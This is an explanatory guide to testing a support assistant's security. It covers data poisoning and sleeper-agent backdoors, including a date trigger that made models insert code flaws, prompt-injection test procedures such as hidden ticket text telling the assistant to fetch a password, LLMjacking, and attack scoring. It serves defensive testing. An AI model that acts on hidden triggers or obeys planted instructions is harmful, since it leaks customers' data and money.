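Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned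 documents into the training data, each pairing a trigger phrase with meaningless text.

The researchers then checked whether the trigger made each model produce gibberish, and whether the model still wrote normally without it. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens:

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data

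420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the largest model's training data

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. An attacker could write 250 web pages quickly, although getting them through a developer's data filters may be harder.

The main experiment tested a narrow behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy for a model to learn and for users to notice. It doesn't involve stealing data or issuing refunds. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones. In smaller fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues taught models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. This is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond gibberish, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a leading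 model to misuse a refund tool.

Later work has made some backdoors easier to find. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a scanner that exploits models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then searches them for text that acts as a trigger. It found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But it needs the model's weights, so the shop could scan a model it had downloaded but not the one it rents.

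### What a penetration test can establish

Penetration testers can check the inventory by listing the packages, model files, skills and tool servers on the running system and comparing them with the bill of materials. They should include packages that other packages installed, since that was how LiteLLM reached the developer who discovered the attack. They also recompute the hashes of the installed files and compare them with the approved hashes. A match shows that a file has not changed since it was approved, but it may have been malicious from the start.

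Isolation limits the damage from a malicious component that passes those checks. The testers can replace the embedding model's software with a harmless program that tries to read the payment provider's key and contact an outside server. The shop passes if both attempts fail and document search still works when the testers put the real software back.

To check provider routing, the testers compare the gateway's records with the shop's list of approved providers. They also make the approved provider unavailable to see whether the gateway rejects the request or sends it elsewhere without notice. The gateway's records may not show what happens after the first provider receives the request, so the testers should also add canaries to the prompts.

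The shop needs to send many canaries over a long period to detect theft reliably. If a thief copies traffic 1% of the time, 20 canaries sent at random times have an 18% chance of including at least one that the thief copies. With 300 canaries the chance is 95%, but the test detects the theft only if the thief uses what was copied. A two-week test in early October would have missed the thefts in the largest breach that Dragos found, so the shop should keep sending canaries after release.

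Penetration testing cannot prove that a model has no hidden trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. A trigger could also be longer, or be a circumstance such as a date. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated a date trigger with models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. The models still behaved this way after standard safety training.

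The testers can still measure how much harm a triggered model could do. They can reuse the stand-in program from the output sink tests and have it request every refund and customer record that the tools offer. If the refund code rejects every request that breaks the shop's rules, a hidden trigger in the rented model cannot get around those rules either.

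## How can an application's computing budget be abused?

The refund code limits how much money the kitchen shop's assistant can pay out, but not how much the assistant costs to run. The shop pays its model provider for every token, while a customer can submit a ticket for free. OWASP's category for this problem is unbounded consumption, which also covers outages and copying of the model. The 2026 entry focuses on the imbalance in cost, and Invicti quotes its warning that attackers can "trigger disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves".

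### What a single request can cost

Providers usually charge less for input tokens, which are everything in the context window, than for output tokens. Suppose the shop pays $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An ordinary request has 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, while the largest request the application permits has 200,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens.

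ordinary request: 0.60 cents for input + 0.75 cents for output = 1.35 cents

largest request: 60 cents for input + 45 cents for output = 1.05 dollars

The largest request costs about 78 times as much as the ordinary one. If the shop accepts up to 60 requests a minute, a day of ordinary requests at that rate costs about $1,170, and a day of the largest ones costs about $90,700. Both days stay within the request limit, so that limit does not control spending.

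A customer can lengthen the input by pasting in a document, and the output by asking for something elaborate. Many models also generate reasoning tokens, which are intermediate working that the customer may never see, and providers generally charge for these as output. At the shop's prices, a one-sentence reply that follows 20,000 reasoning tokens costs 30 cents.

Agents multiply the cost further because the application normally resends the whole context window at every step. Suppose a task starts with 2,000 tokens, each step adds 1,500 tokens of tool calls and results, and the model writes 200 tokens per step. Five steps cost $0.09, but 50 steps cost $5.96, or 66 times as much for ten times as many steps. Many providers discount repeated input, which reduces the difference but does not remove it.

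An application can also overspend without an attacker. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget as an attack can, since a failed step may trigger repeated retries. *Who Cares About LLM costs?*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, adds that a wordy system prompt or a long pasted document can multiply the cost of a request without any change to the code.

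### Outages and runaway bills

The same flood of requests can cause an outage or a large bill, depending on which limit it reaches first. Providers often limit the tokens a customer can use per minute. If the shop's limit is 2 million input tokens, ten of the largest requests use it up, and everyone else gets an error until the next minute. An hour-long outage caused this way would add 630 dollars to the shop's bill, so the lost service could easily harm the shop more than the extra charge.

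With a much larger allowance, the assistant would keep working and the bill would keep growing. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* calls this "denial of wallet". Cohen points out that one request to an agent may also start programs, rent cloud computers and use up quotas on outside services, none of which appears on the model provider's bill.

### Stolen access keys

An API key is a code that identifies a customer to a provider, and anyone who has it can send requests at that customer's expense. A thief with the shop's key can send requests directly to the provider, bypassing the limits built into the shop's assistant. The cloud security company Sysdig calls this practice "LLMjacking" and dates its emergence to May 2024. Keys can leak through a supplier, as in the LiteLLM compromise, or through a company's own mistakes.

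METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, described a theft of model access. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. A flaw in the largely AI-written application silently disabled the login. Attackers found the server, got an agent to reveal its key, and used about 600,000 dollars' worth of model access over three weeks.

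METR didn't have to pay that amount because the model's developer had given it free access. But this also meant that no bill or budget would stop the thieves, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. Its staff were used to very heavy usage and to spurious error messages from large experiments. Their internal dashboard also didn't show everyone the requests that the provider was rejecting for exceeding its rate limits. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and reduced the number of meaningless alarms.

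Other victims have faced real charges. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) includes several cases described by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in individual incidents and totalled $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies. These cases were serious enough for a company to call in Mandiant, so they show how large the losses can get but not what a typical theft costs.

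Small companies can run up large bills too. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that three developers in Mexico, who usually spent 180 dollars a month on AI services, were charged 82,000 dollars after someone allegedly stole their key and used it for two days in February 2026. One of them described the incident on Reddit and said Google had not offered to reduce the bill.

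Criminals have long used hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency, which runs up costs gradually, but Mandiant found that stolen model access can produce a huge bill within hours. Someone who checks the bill at the end of the month will notice far too late. The costs may rise so quickly partly because stolen access is resold. Muncaster describes gateways called "LLM mixers" that pool stolen access and sell it to other criminals.

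Red Canary recommends keys that expire quickly and permit only what a task needs, and a procedure for quickly replacing exposed keys. Short-lived keys would have given METR limited protection, because the attackers had given themselves lasting access to the server and could have collected each new key. An overall spending limit, which METR lacked, would have capped the attackers' spending however they got the key, although METR would have had to set it above the cost of its largest experiments.

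### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who wants to copy a model can send it many questions and train another model on the answers. PYMNTS's *Google Warns Against Thieves Using APIs to Clone AI Models* explains that these attacks use legitimate access, so the copier doesn't need to break in or steal a key. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported an increase in attempts to copy Google's models, often by private companies.

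A well-known early example, listed in OWASP's references, is Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers released in 2023. They trained it on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Collecting 52,000 ordinary replies from the shop's assistant would cost the shop about 700 dollars. Those replies would not be enough to copy all the abilities of the rented model, but they might be enough to imitate a narrow support assistant, including any behaviour the shop had paid to develop.

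Copying is hard to detect from spending alone because every request can look normal. OWASP recommends request quotas and advises developers to reveal no more than necessary about the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, since these give a copier much more information than the chosen words do. It also suggests watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in the output that may later help identify a copy. Testers can check that the quota works and that the application doesn't return probabilities, but they can't show that the shop would notice a patient copier who spreads questions across many accounts.

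### Limits that count money

According to Invicti, the 2026 entry calls for spending caps, circuit breakers for agents, and controls that count tokens. A circuit breaker is code that stops further calls when consumption becomes abnormal. Cohen's more detailed list adds budgets for each user and session, timeouts, and limits on steps, tool calls and simultaneous requests.

| Control | What it limits | What it can miss |
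|---|---|---|
| Maximum input and output length | The cost of one model call | A large number of calls |
| Budget per user and session | Spending by one account or conversation | Many fake accounts, a stolen key |
| Cap on steps and tool calls | An agent that keeps looping | A few very expensive steps |
| Timeout | How long one task can run | Many fast calls made in parallel |
| Limit on simultaneous requests | Sudden bursts | Steady use all day |
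| Circuit breaker | Abnormal use across the application | Use that stays just below the threshold |
| Spending cap at the provider | Everything charged to the account or key | Costs at other suppliers |

Length limits are easy to add. If the shop allowed at most 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the largest request would cost 3.9 cents instead of 1.05 dollars. The output limit must leave room for reasoning tokens, or the model may reach the limit before it answers. At 60 requests a minute, the bill could still reach about 3,370 dollars a day, so the shop also needs to cap the total.

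Suppose the assistant normally handles 2,000 requests a day for a total of 27 dollars, and the shop caps daily spending at 100 dollars. Without length limits, an attacker sending 60 of the largest requests a minute would reach the cap in under two minutes. The cap would prevent a ruinous bill, but it would also make the assistant unavailable to everyone for the rest of the day.

Per-user budgets make that outage harder to cause. A customer with 50 cents a day can send 37 ordinary requests but none of the largest. An attacker would then need 200 accounts to exhaust the shop's 100 dollars, which is not many if accounts are free. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes an AI video company that offered free trials and received more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from only 251 internet addresses. The shop could reserve the full budget for customers who have placed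 an order, so that an attacker would have to buy something with each extra account.

The controls also have to work while a task is running. Microsoft points out in an article on the cost of agents that the bill arrives too late to stop overspending, and that a typical gateway handles each request separately, while one agent task may consist of many. The shop's code should therefore label every model call with its task and customer and add up the cost while the task runs. Citadelo also recommends limiting fan-out, where one task starts several others. Otherwise an agent limited to ten steps could start ten more agents with ten steps each.

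### Testing the limits in staging

Testers can check that a spending limit works without running up a large bill by setting it very low in staging, a separate copy of the application that no customer depends on. Staging should have its own provider key with a small budget, so that a mistake in the test cannot spend much of the shop's money or interrupt the live assistant.

Suppose the testers give Maya, one of the shop's test customers, a 10-cent budget and send ordinary questions from her account. At 1.35 cents each, seven questions cost 9.45 cents and an eighth would exceed the budget. The application should refuse the eighth before it calls the provider. The testers have to confirm this in the provider's usage records, because an application can display a refusal and still make the call. They should also compare the shop's own cost figures with the provider's to see whether the code fails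 to count reasoning tokens or retries.

Tom, the other test customer, should still get answers after Maya's budget runs out. If the shop has set an alert at 80% of a budget, the employee on duty should receive it within the shop's chosen time, such as five minutes. A log entry that nobody reads doesn't count as an alert. When the budget resets, Maya should be able to use the assistant again, and the application should not automatically run the requests it refused earlier.

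The limit may also interrupt a task halfway through. If the assistant issues a refund and then reaches the limit before telling the customer, a later retry must not issue the refund again. The testers can set the budget to run out at this point, using a test order and a payment system that moves no real money.

To test the cap on steps, testers can replace the model with the stand-in program from the output sink tests and have it request the same order lookup every time. If the cap is ten, the order system should receive ten lookups, and the application should then stop and pass the ticket to staff. The testers should count the lookups in the order system itself, because connecting code that tries each failed lookup three times can turn ten steps into 30 calls.

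Budgets can fail when several requests arrive together. If Maya has 2 cents left and sends five questions at once, the application may check the balance for all five before it subtracts anything, and then answer them all. It should set aside each request's maximum cost before answering and return the unused part afterwards. The testers should also switch off the service that tracks spending. The application passes if it then refuses new requests or falls back to something cheap, such as a plain search of the help articles. If it keeps answering without a limit, it has the same kind of fault as METR's login page.

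These checks all go through the application, so they don't show how much a thief could spend with a stolen key. To test that, the testers send ordinary requests directly to the provider with the staging key until they reach its spending cap. Some keys allow only alerts, or no limit at all, and the shop needs to know this before release. If there is a cap, the testers should measure how quickly it takes effect. If the provider updates its totals only every ten minutes, a thief who sends 60 of the largest requests a minute could spend another 630 dollars after reaching the cap.

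Finally, someone has to compare the live settings with the ones the shop approved. A cap that stopped Maya at 10 cents in staging won't protect the shop if the live limit is 100,000 dollars.

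## How is a test before release planned and run?

Each test described so far checks one part of the kitchen shop's assistant, such as the retriever, the support dashboard or the spending limits. Before release, the shop has to combine these tests into a plan, add attacks on the complete application and decide which results would stop the launch. It also has to decide what to buy, and suppliers use the same names for quite different work.

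### Four activities that suppliers sell under one name

A model evaluation gives a model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. An automated scan sends a catalogue of known attacks and lists which ones appear to have worked. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a defined system, and it ends with a report. AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system's behaviour. It has a wider scope than a penetration test and often includes testing for harmful content.

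| Activity | What it examines at the shop | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | The rented model, usually without the shop's tools and documents | A model that obeys planted instructions more often than its rivals | Faults in the shop's own code |
| Automated scan | The model or the chat window | Known attacks that work again after an update | New attacks, and harm outside the reply, such as a refund |
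| Penetration test | The application, within an agreed scope and time | A route from a ticket to another customer's data | Anything out of scope, often including offensive replies |
| AI red teaming | The assistant's behaviour towards attackers and customers | An unexpected way to mislead the assistant | Ordinary software flaws, if the team has no security testers |

Even OWASP's publications differ on what red teaming covers. The OWASP AI Exchange treats security testing of AI as part of red teaming and leaves conventional penetration testing to other guides. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) includes model evaluation in red teaming, along with tests of the application's interfaces and storage. It advises everyone involved to agree on the scope and objectives first. A buyer comparing two quotes should therefore ask which components the testers will attack and what access they need.

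NVIDIA described running its own scanner, garak, as a highest-priority check before it releases a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still gave the company 0% for open-ended red teaming by third parties, because scanning for known attacks does not replace having experts look for risks that nobody has listed. The red teaming criterion is narrow, and a scanner can try far more cases than people could by hand.

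### Scope, access and permission

OWASP recommends starting with the applications that matter most to the business or handle sensitive data, and notes that internal applications may be less risky than public ones. The shop has only one assistant, so it should prioritize by feature, testing how the assistant handles refunds and customers' data before testing the tone of its replies.

The testers will need a staging copy of the application, the two test customers, the logs, the system prompt and the tool descriptions. They need the prompt even though the shop might prefer to withhold it for realism, because a real attacker can spend months working it out and the testers may have only two weeks. The shop should already be assuming that outsiders can discover the prompt.

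The shop can authorise attacks on its own code but not on the model provider's servers or the parcel-tracking company's. In the University of Washington master's thesis *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar (2026) attacked only purpose-built applications, partly to avoid the legal and ethical problems of testing other people's systems. The shop can avoid these problems by replacing outside services with harmless imitations or getting written permission to test them.

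The OWASP AI Exchange recommends a team with experience in both AI and attacking software. The shop should add someone who knows the refund policy, since an outside tester may not recognise an improper refund.

### The OWASP AI Exchange's procedure for prompt injection

The OWASP AI Exchange sets out nine steps. Testers first collect state-of-the-art attacks from public collections or a testing tool and check that the set covers the known strategies. They set aside any attack whose success the company would accept. For example, the shop may not mind if a customer gets the assistant to write a poem, but the testers should keep that attack on file in case the shop changes its mind.

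They then tailor the attacks to the application. A general collection of attacks contains nothing about kettles or refund limits, so the testers have to study the shop's tools and work out how to cause the most harm. They might aim to get a refund that breaks the rules, obtain another customer's address, and send data out through a link.

The third step pairs each attack with a detection, so that a program can run most of the test. The program should check for harm where it would occur, such as in the test payment system's records for an improper refund, or in the log of the testers' own server for a link. When an attack triggers actions elsewhere, the Exchange considers such checks more effective than scanning the reply. An assistant may say it issued a refund when it did not, or issue one without mentioning it.

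In one of the Exchange's examples, a support ticket contains hidden text telling the assistant to fetch a password. The detection for this attack checks for a call to the password tool followed by any tool call that sends data out. Testers should also record attempts in which the assistant makes only the first call, because a slightly changed attack might succeed. Offensive or misleading replies often have no fixed pattern, so another model or a person has to judge them.

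The fourth step adds indirect routes. At the shop, hostile text could arrive in a delivery note, a resolved ticket or a reply from the parcel-tracking server, as well as in a new ticket. The Exchange suggests building a test interface if necessary, so that the text passes through the same filters and code as real untrusted data. Pasting a delivery note into the chat window would test the wrong route, because the application may filter or label delivery notes and chat messages differently.

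Next, the testers change the wording, encoding or formatting of each attack, since a filter may recognise one version and miss another. The Exchange gives these results little weight when estimating risk. If an attack works only after 50 variations, the filter will stop people who are just playing around, but someone who wants money can use a free tool to produce the variations.

The sixth step is to run everything several times, because the model's replies vary. Suppose the testers have 40 tailored attacks, four routes, five versions of each attack and ten repeats:

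40 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 8,000 attempts

At 1.35 cents for an ordinary request, the run costs at least 108 dollars, and at 60 requests a minute it takes a little over two hours. The shop's daily limits of 50 cents per customer and 100 dollars for the whole application would interrupt it. A script that doesn't check for errors would count the blocked attempts as attacks that the assistant resisted. Jannawar warns of a similar mistake when a tool sends requests faster than the application accepts them. The testers should raise the limits for this run, record the change and exclude every attempt that ended in an error.

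In the seventh step, people examine the successful attacks and judge how much harm each would do. They fail the application if the harm is unacceptable given how likely an attacker is to get the input into the system. The Exchange tells testers to assume that attackers already know every attack in the set, so the likelihood depends mostly on access. For example, anyone can write a ticket to the shop, but changing a help article requires a staff account.

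A successful attack can be acceptable if staff can respond fast enough to prevent the harm. They can cancel an improper refund if an alert reaches them before the payment leaves the bank, but they can't undo the disclosure of an address once a stranger has read it.

The last step is to repeat the test regularly, at least before each deployment, with an updated set of attacks.

### Why the setup has to match production

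The OWASP AI Exchange recommends that testers attack the application's interface, using the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. Suppose the shop's testers instead send the 8,000 attempts straight to the rented model, and 400 succeed. That figure could be too high, because the application's filters might have stopped some of those attempts. It could also be too low, because the model on its own has no refund tool to misuse and no delivery notes to read. The testers would have to run the test again to correct the figure.

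Small differences between staging and production can matter. Some providers offer a model name that always points to their latest version, so the shop could test one model in May and release another in June without changing its code. The testers should record the exact model version. Staging needs invented customers and a payment system that moves no real money, but the testers should justify any other difference from production and record it in the report.

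As with document search, the testers should first confirm that each control works in normal use. Otherwise, if an attack gets past a filter, they can't tell whether the attack defeated the filter or the filter was never switched on.

Tool permissions need a test without the model because the model's refusals can hide a fault in them. If the model refuses all 8,000 attempts, the refund code never receives an improper request, so the test doesn't show whether that code would reject one. The testers should also send requests directly to the refund tool, as in the output sink tests.

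Finally, the testers need to send harmless requests, which the Exchange calls positive testing, because an assistant that refused everything would pass every attack test but be useless. The harmless set should include tickets that look suspicious, such as one from a customer who asks the shop to disregard an earlier message because the receipt has turned up. A filter that wrongly blocks 3% of 2,000 requests a day turns away 60 genuine requests daily. The testers should measure the share of harmless requests blocked again after every fix, since the easiest way to stop more attacks is to block more requests of every kind.

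### What OWASP's testing guides cover

OWASP (2025) published version 1 of its AI Testing Guide on 26 November 2025. The guide divides its test cases among four layers. In December 2025, OWASP's public repository held 32 test files: 14 for the application layer, seven for the model layer, six for the infrastructure layer and five for the data layer.

Application tests include direct and indirect prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe output and the limits on an agent's behaviour. Model tests cover poisoned training sets and attempts to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Infrastructure tests include supply chain tampering and resource exhaustion, and data tests include exposure of training data.

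Some of the 32 tests have little to do with security. They cover biased content, explainability, the diversity of data sets, and consent to the use of data. OWASP included them because it regards trustworthiness as the objective and security as only part of it. A company that pays for "the full OWASP AI test" may therefore get several days of work that it didn't expect. It may also get less testing of the model and data layers than it expected, because many of those tests need weights or training data that only the model's provider has.

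The guide draws on the 2025 edition of the Top 10, so testers who report against the 2026 edition have to match the guide's tests to the new categories on their own. For example, the test for prompt disclosure now falls under the broader category of hidden context exposure.

The GenAI Red Teaming Guide came out in January 2025 and organises the work into four phases, which follow the parts of the system:

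- Model evaluation looks for weaknesses in the model itself, such as toxic or biased output.
- Implementation evaluation tests the prompts, filters and guardrails that the developers have added.
- System evaluation covers the whole application, including its interfaces, storage and connections to other services.
- Runtime evaluation examines how users, other agents and outside parties could manipulate the application in use.

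For the shop, the second and third of these deserve most of the time, because that is where its own code is.

OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page now also lists a GenAI Red Teaming Manual with eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes the phases in order. Testers plan the work, gather information about the target, map possible entry points, and attack. They then check whether a compromise can last or spread, measure the damage, report, and help with repairs. The check for lasting compromise is useful for the shop because its document store is open to stored injection. The manual was open for public comment in July 2026, so its details may change.

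The OWASP AI Exchange divides the scope of a penetration test for agents into four layers. The reasoning layer covers attempts to redirect the model, and the tool layer covers unauthorised or altered tool calls. The infrastructure layer includes credentials, gateways and logs, and testers should confirm that an attacked agent can't suppress or change the record of its actions. The last layer is communication between agents, where one agent might impersonate another or tamper with its messages. The shop has only one agent, so its report can state that this layer doesn't apply.

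The Exchange also recommends testing with attacks that develop over many messages, because a model that refuses a request in its first reply may comply by its tenth. It recommends testing the people who approve an agent's actions as well, for instance with urgent or confusing requests.

### A test plan for the kitchen shop

The plan below has one row for each category in the 2026 list. Earlier sections describe its tests of the retriever, the output sinks, the supply chain and the budgets.

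| Category | Question | Where the test enters | What counts as failure | Who fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Can a stranger's text make the assistant break the shop's rules? | Tickets, delivery notes, parcel-tracking replies | A harmful tool call or link that the attacker chose | Assistant's developers |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Can Maya get Tom's data? | Retriever and chat window, from Maya's account | Tom's canary in Maya's context window, replies or tool calls | Search developers |
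| Excessive agency | Does code enforce every refund rule? | Refund tool, without the model | Payment on someone else's order, a second refund or more than 50 dollars | Payment developers |
| Supply chain | Does the running system match the approved inventory? | Server, with permission to read files | An unlisted package or a changed hash | Operations staff |
| Data and model poisoning | Can a customer's text change what the assistant tells others? | Resolved tickets and the help article editor | A false ticket alters a policy answer, or a customer can edit an article | Owner of the document store |
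| Unbounded consumption | Do the budgets stop spending? | Chat window and the staging key | The provider records a call after the limit | Operations staff |
| Misinformation | Does the assistant state the policy correctly? | Chat window, with 300 policy questions | More wrong answers than the shop agreed to accept | Support manager and assistant's developers |
| Hidden context exposure | Would publishing the hidden context do harm? | System prompt and tool descriptions | A key, private data or a rule that no code enforces | Assistant's developers |
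| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Could a thief read tickets from a copied vector store? | A backup containing invented tickets | A readable backup, or a recovered name or address | Database administrator |
| Improper output handling | Do the screens neutralise forbidden markup? | Stand-in program in place of the model | The marker text takes effect | Web developers |

A tester with only a customer account could complete little of this plan beyond the misinformation tests and some of the prompt injection tests. Jannawar found similar limits when trying to cover the 2025 list by sending prompts to an application. Supply chain and poisoning risks could not be tested that way, and excessive agency and embedding weaknesses showed only indirect symptoms. Jannawar concludes that any tool claiming complete coverage through prompts alone is "overstating its capability".

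Agreeing before the test who will fix which faults avoids arguments later. Jannawar's software helps assign faults by sending the same attacks to the application and to a separate reference model. If the reference model refuses and the application complies, the software attributes the weakness to the application. This inference is only safe if both use the same underlying model, since two models may differ for reasons unrelated to the application. The shop could make a fairer comparison by sending the attacks to its rented model with and without the shop's system prompt.

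The shop should test the ordinary code before starting the long prompt injection run. Those tests are quick and give clear answers. A later fix to the refund tool or the dashboard could change the results of the prompt injection run, and the testers may then have to repeat its 8,000 attempts.

### What garak, PyRIT and promptfoo automate

Three open-source tools can automate much of the repetitive work. Garak, a scanner from NVIDIA, pairs probes that send attacks with detectors that examine the replies. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counted 33 categories of probes, most containing one to five probes. Garak suits a quick check of many known attacks, and testers can rerun it whenever the model changes.

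PyRIT is a Microsoft toolkit for testers who want to build their own attacks. It can run a conversation in which one model writes the attacks and another evaluates each reply and decides whether to continue. This makes it more useful than a fixed catalogue for attacks that build up over several messages. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), it also works with images, audio, video and files.

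Promptfoo reads its tests from a configuration file, generates attacks, grades the replies and can run automatically whenever developers change the code. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying the company behind the tool and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. According to its repository, Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and still open source under the MIT licence. The OWASP AI Exchange's 2024 review mentions a separate commercial licence for the red-teaming code, so a company that wants to modify that code should check the current terms.

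All three tools therefore belong to companies that sell AI products. A buyer using promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's models and a competitor's would be relying on software that OpenAI owns. Promptfoo has promised to keep supporting a range of providers, and outsiders can inspect its open-source code. The buyer can also rerun a sample of the tests with another tool.

In the OWASP AI Exchange's procedure, these tools can supply attacks, vary them, send them repeatedly and apply detections. They don't come with details about the shop, such as its 50-dollar refund limit or the fact that a delivery note reaches the model. Someone still has to connect the tool to the checkout form and the payment records, tailor the attacks and judge the harm. Without those connections, a scan of the shop's assistant mostly tests the rented model.

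### A comparison of four scanners

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues compared garak and PyRIT with Giskard, which can adapt its attacks to a description of the application, and Meta's CyberSecEval, which focuses on insecure code. They ran the tools against four models, using about 5,000 prompts in all, and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the tools' classifications.

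Garak had the widest variety of attacks and, according to Brokman and colleagues, the most effective ones. Its reported success rates ranged from about 20% to nearly 70%, depending on the type of attack. But it also made the most mistakes in detecting successful attacks, with an error rate of up to 37%. PyRIT, which used a language model as the judge, was the most reliable. Garak's lead in effectiveness is therefore uncertain, because it was measured partly by garak's own verdicts. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem remained in a later version of garak, where the choice of judge noticeably affected the verdicts in 22 of 25 attack categories.

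The comparison used models without tools, private documents or a company's filters around them, so it doesn't show which scanner would find the most faults in the shop's support assistant. It is still a good reason to check a sample of any scanner's verdicts by hand.

### Testing in the build pipeline

A build pipeline is the series of automatic steps that turns a code change into a new version of the application. If the pipeline includes security tests, a change can't go live until they pass. SANS's *SEC536*, a course on penetration testing of AI systems, describes a pattern in which the first run usually fails, the developers add or tighten controls, and later versions must pass the same tests to proceed. OWASP's new manual likewise recommends turning each successful attack into a permanent test, according to NeuralTrust.

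Jannawar's thesis illustrates what such a set of tests can find. Its library contains 279 prompts, drawn from hacking competitions, an industry red-teaming contest and published research. The targets were a chatbot with basic safety instructions, the same chatbot with a stricter system prompt, and the stricter chatbot with document search added. The table groups the results by the prompts' purpose.

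| Purpose of the prompts | Number | Basic chatbot | Stricter prompt | Stricter prompt with document search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | 85 | 59 (69%) | 24 (28%) | 13 (15%) |
| Getting sensitive data | 52 | 24 (46%) | 4 (8%) | 1 (2%) |
| Harmful or off-topic replies | 30 | 15 (50%) | 6 (20%) | Not run |
| Misinformation | 30 | 13 (43%) | 4 (13%) | 7 (23%) |
| Reaching restricted documents | 82 | Not run | Not run | 33 (40%) |

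The thesis reports overall detection rates of 39.8%, 13.6% and 20.1% for the three versions. These rates are percentages of all 279 prompts, including those that a version never received. Among the prompts each version did receive, the rates are about 56%, 19% and 22%. The stricter system prompt helped considerably but still let through almost one in five attacks.

On the 167 prompts that both stricter versions of the chatbot received, the one with document search did slightly better, with 21 failures against 32, even though the overall rates make it look weaker in general. Its main weakness was the restricted documents, which only prompts written for that purpose could reveal. Jannawar had planted ten canaries in those documents, and four appeared in replies. A company that added document search and reran its old tests would have seen an improvement and missed the leak.

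These figures are rough because the thesis describes some of its results as expected rather than observed, and its totals for the version with document search add up to only 99 verdicts. The large difference between the basic and stricter chatbots is probably real, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

Jannawar also tried a program that rewrites attacks in response to the application's replies. It reported a success against each of the three versions within three to five rounds. The program ran only once per version, and its success formula rewards long replies and the absence of refusal phrases, so a high score doesn't prove that anything secret leaked. The result still fits the wider experience that attacks adapted to their target do better than fixed ones. Once developers have corrected every fault that a fixed library of attacks finds, rerunning the library shows only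 that those faults haven't returned.

The shop could therefore run a limited set of tests after every code change and the full set before a major release or a change of model. The limited set would include the tests of the refund tool, the retriever and the output sinks, along with 100 fixed attacks and 100 harmless tickets. The full set would include 8,000 attempts, with new attacks and human testers.

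The shop needs a rule for fixed attacks because their results can vary between runs. SANS acknowledges that models behave inconsistently and that false alarms occur, so developers will be tempted to rerun a failed build until it passes. If an attack works 1% of the time and the pipeline tries it once per build, about one build in 100 will fail, and the rerun will almost certainly pass. The shop should keep the record of the failed attempt and have someone read it before release. An improper refund in the payment records is still a finding, even if a second run doesn't produce one.

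## How are results counted and scored?

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same support ticket can lead to a refusal in one run and an improper refund in another. If an attack works in 1% of attempts, a tester who tries it once has a 99% chance of seeing it fail. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends that testers report how often they could reproduce a finding, not just a single pass or fail.

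### Three figures called "attack success rate"

Testers use the term "attack success rate" for at least three figures. The rate per attempt is the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. A scenario is one attack sent by one route, such as a delivery note. The rate within k attempts is the rate per scenario when each scenario gets k attempts, so that two tests can be compared.

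The kitchen shop's 8,000 attempts cover 160 scenarios (40 attacks by four routes) with 50 attempts each. Suppose 80 attempts succeed.

| Where the 80 successes occur | Rate per attempt | Rate per scenario, within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Two in each of 40 scenarios | 1% | 25% |
| Forty in each of two scenarios | 1% | 1.25% |

The second result looks better per scenario, but an attacker who finds one of the two weak scenarios will succeed 80% of the time. The shop needs both figures, along with a list of the scenarios that failed.

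If every attempt has the same independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Testers can't safely apply this formula to an average rate. If half of the scenarios never fail and the other half fail 2% of the time, the average is still 1%, but only 43% of scenarios will fail at least once in 100 attempts.

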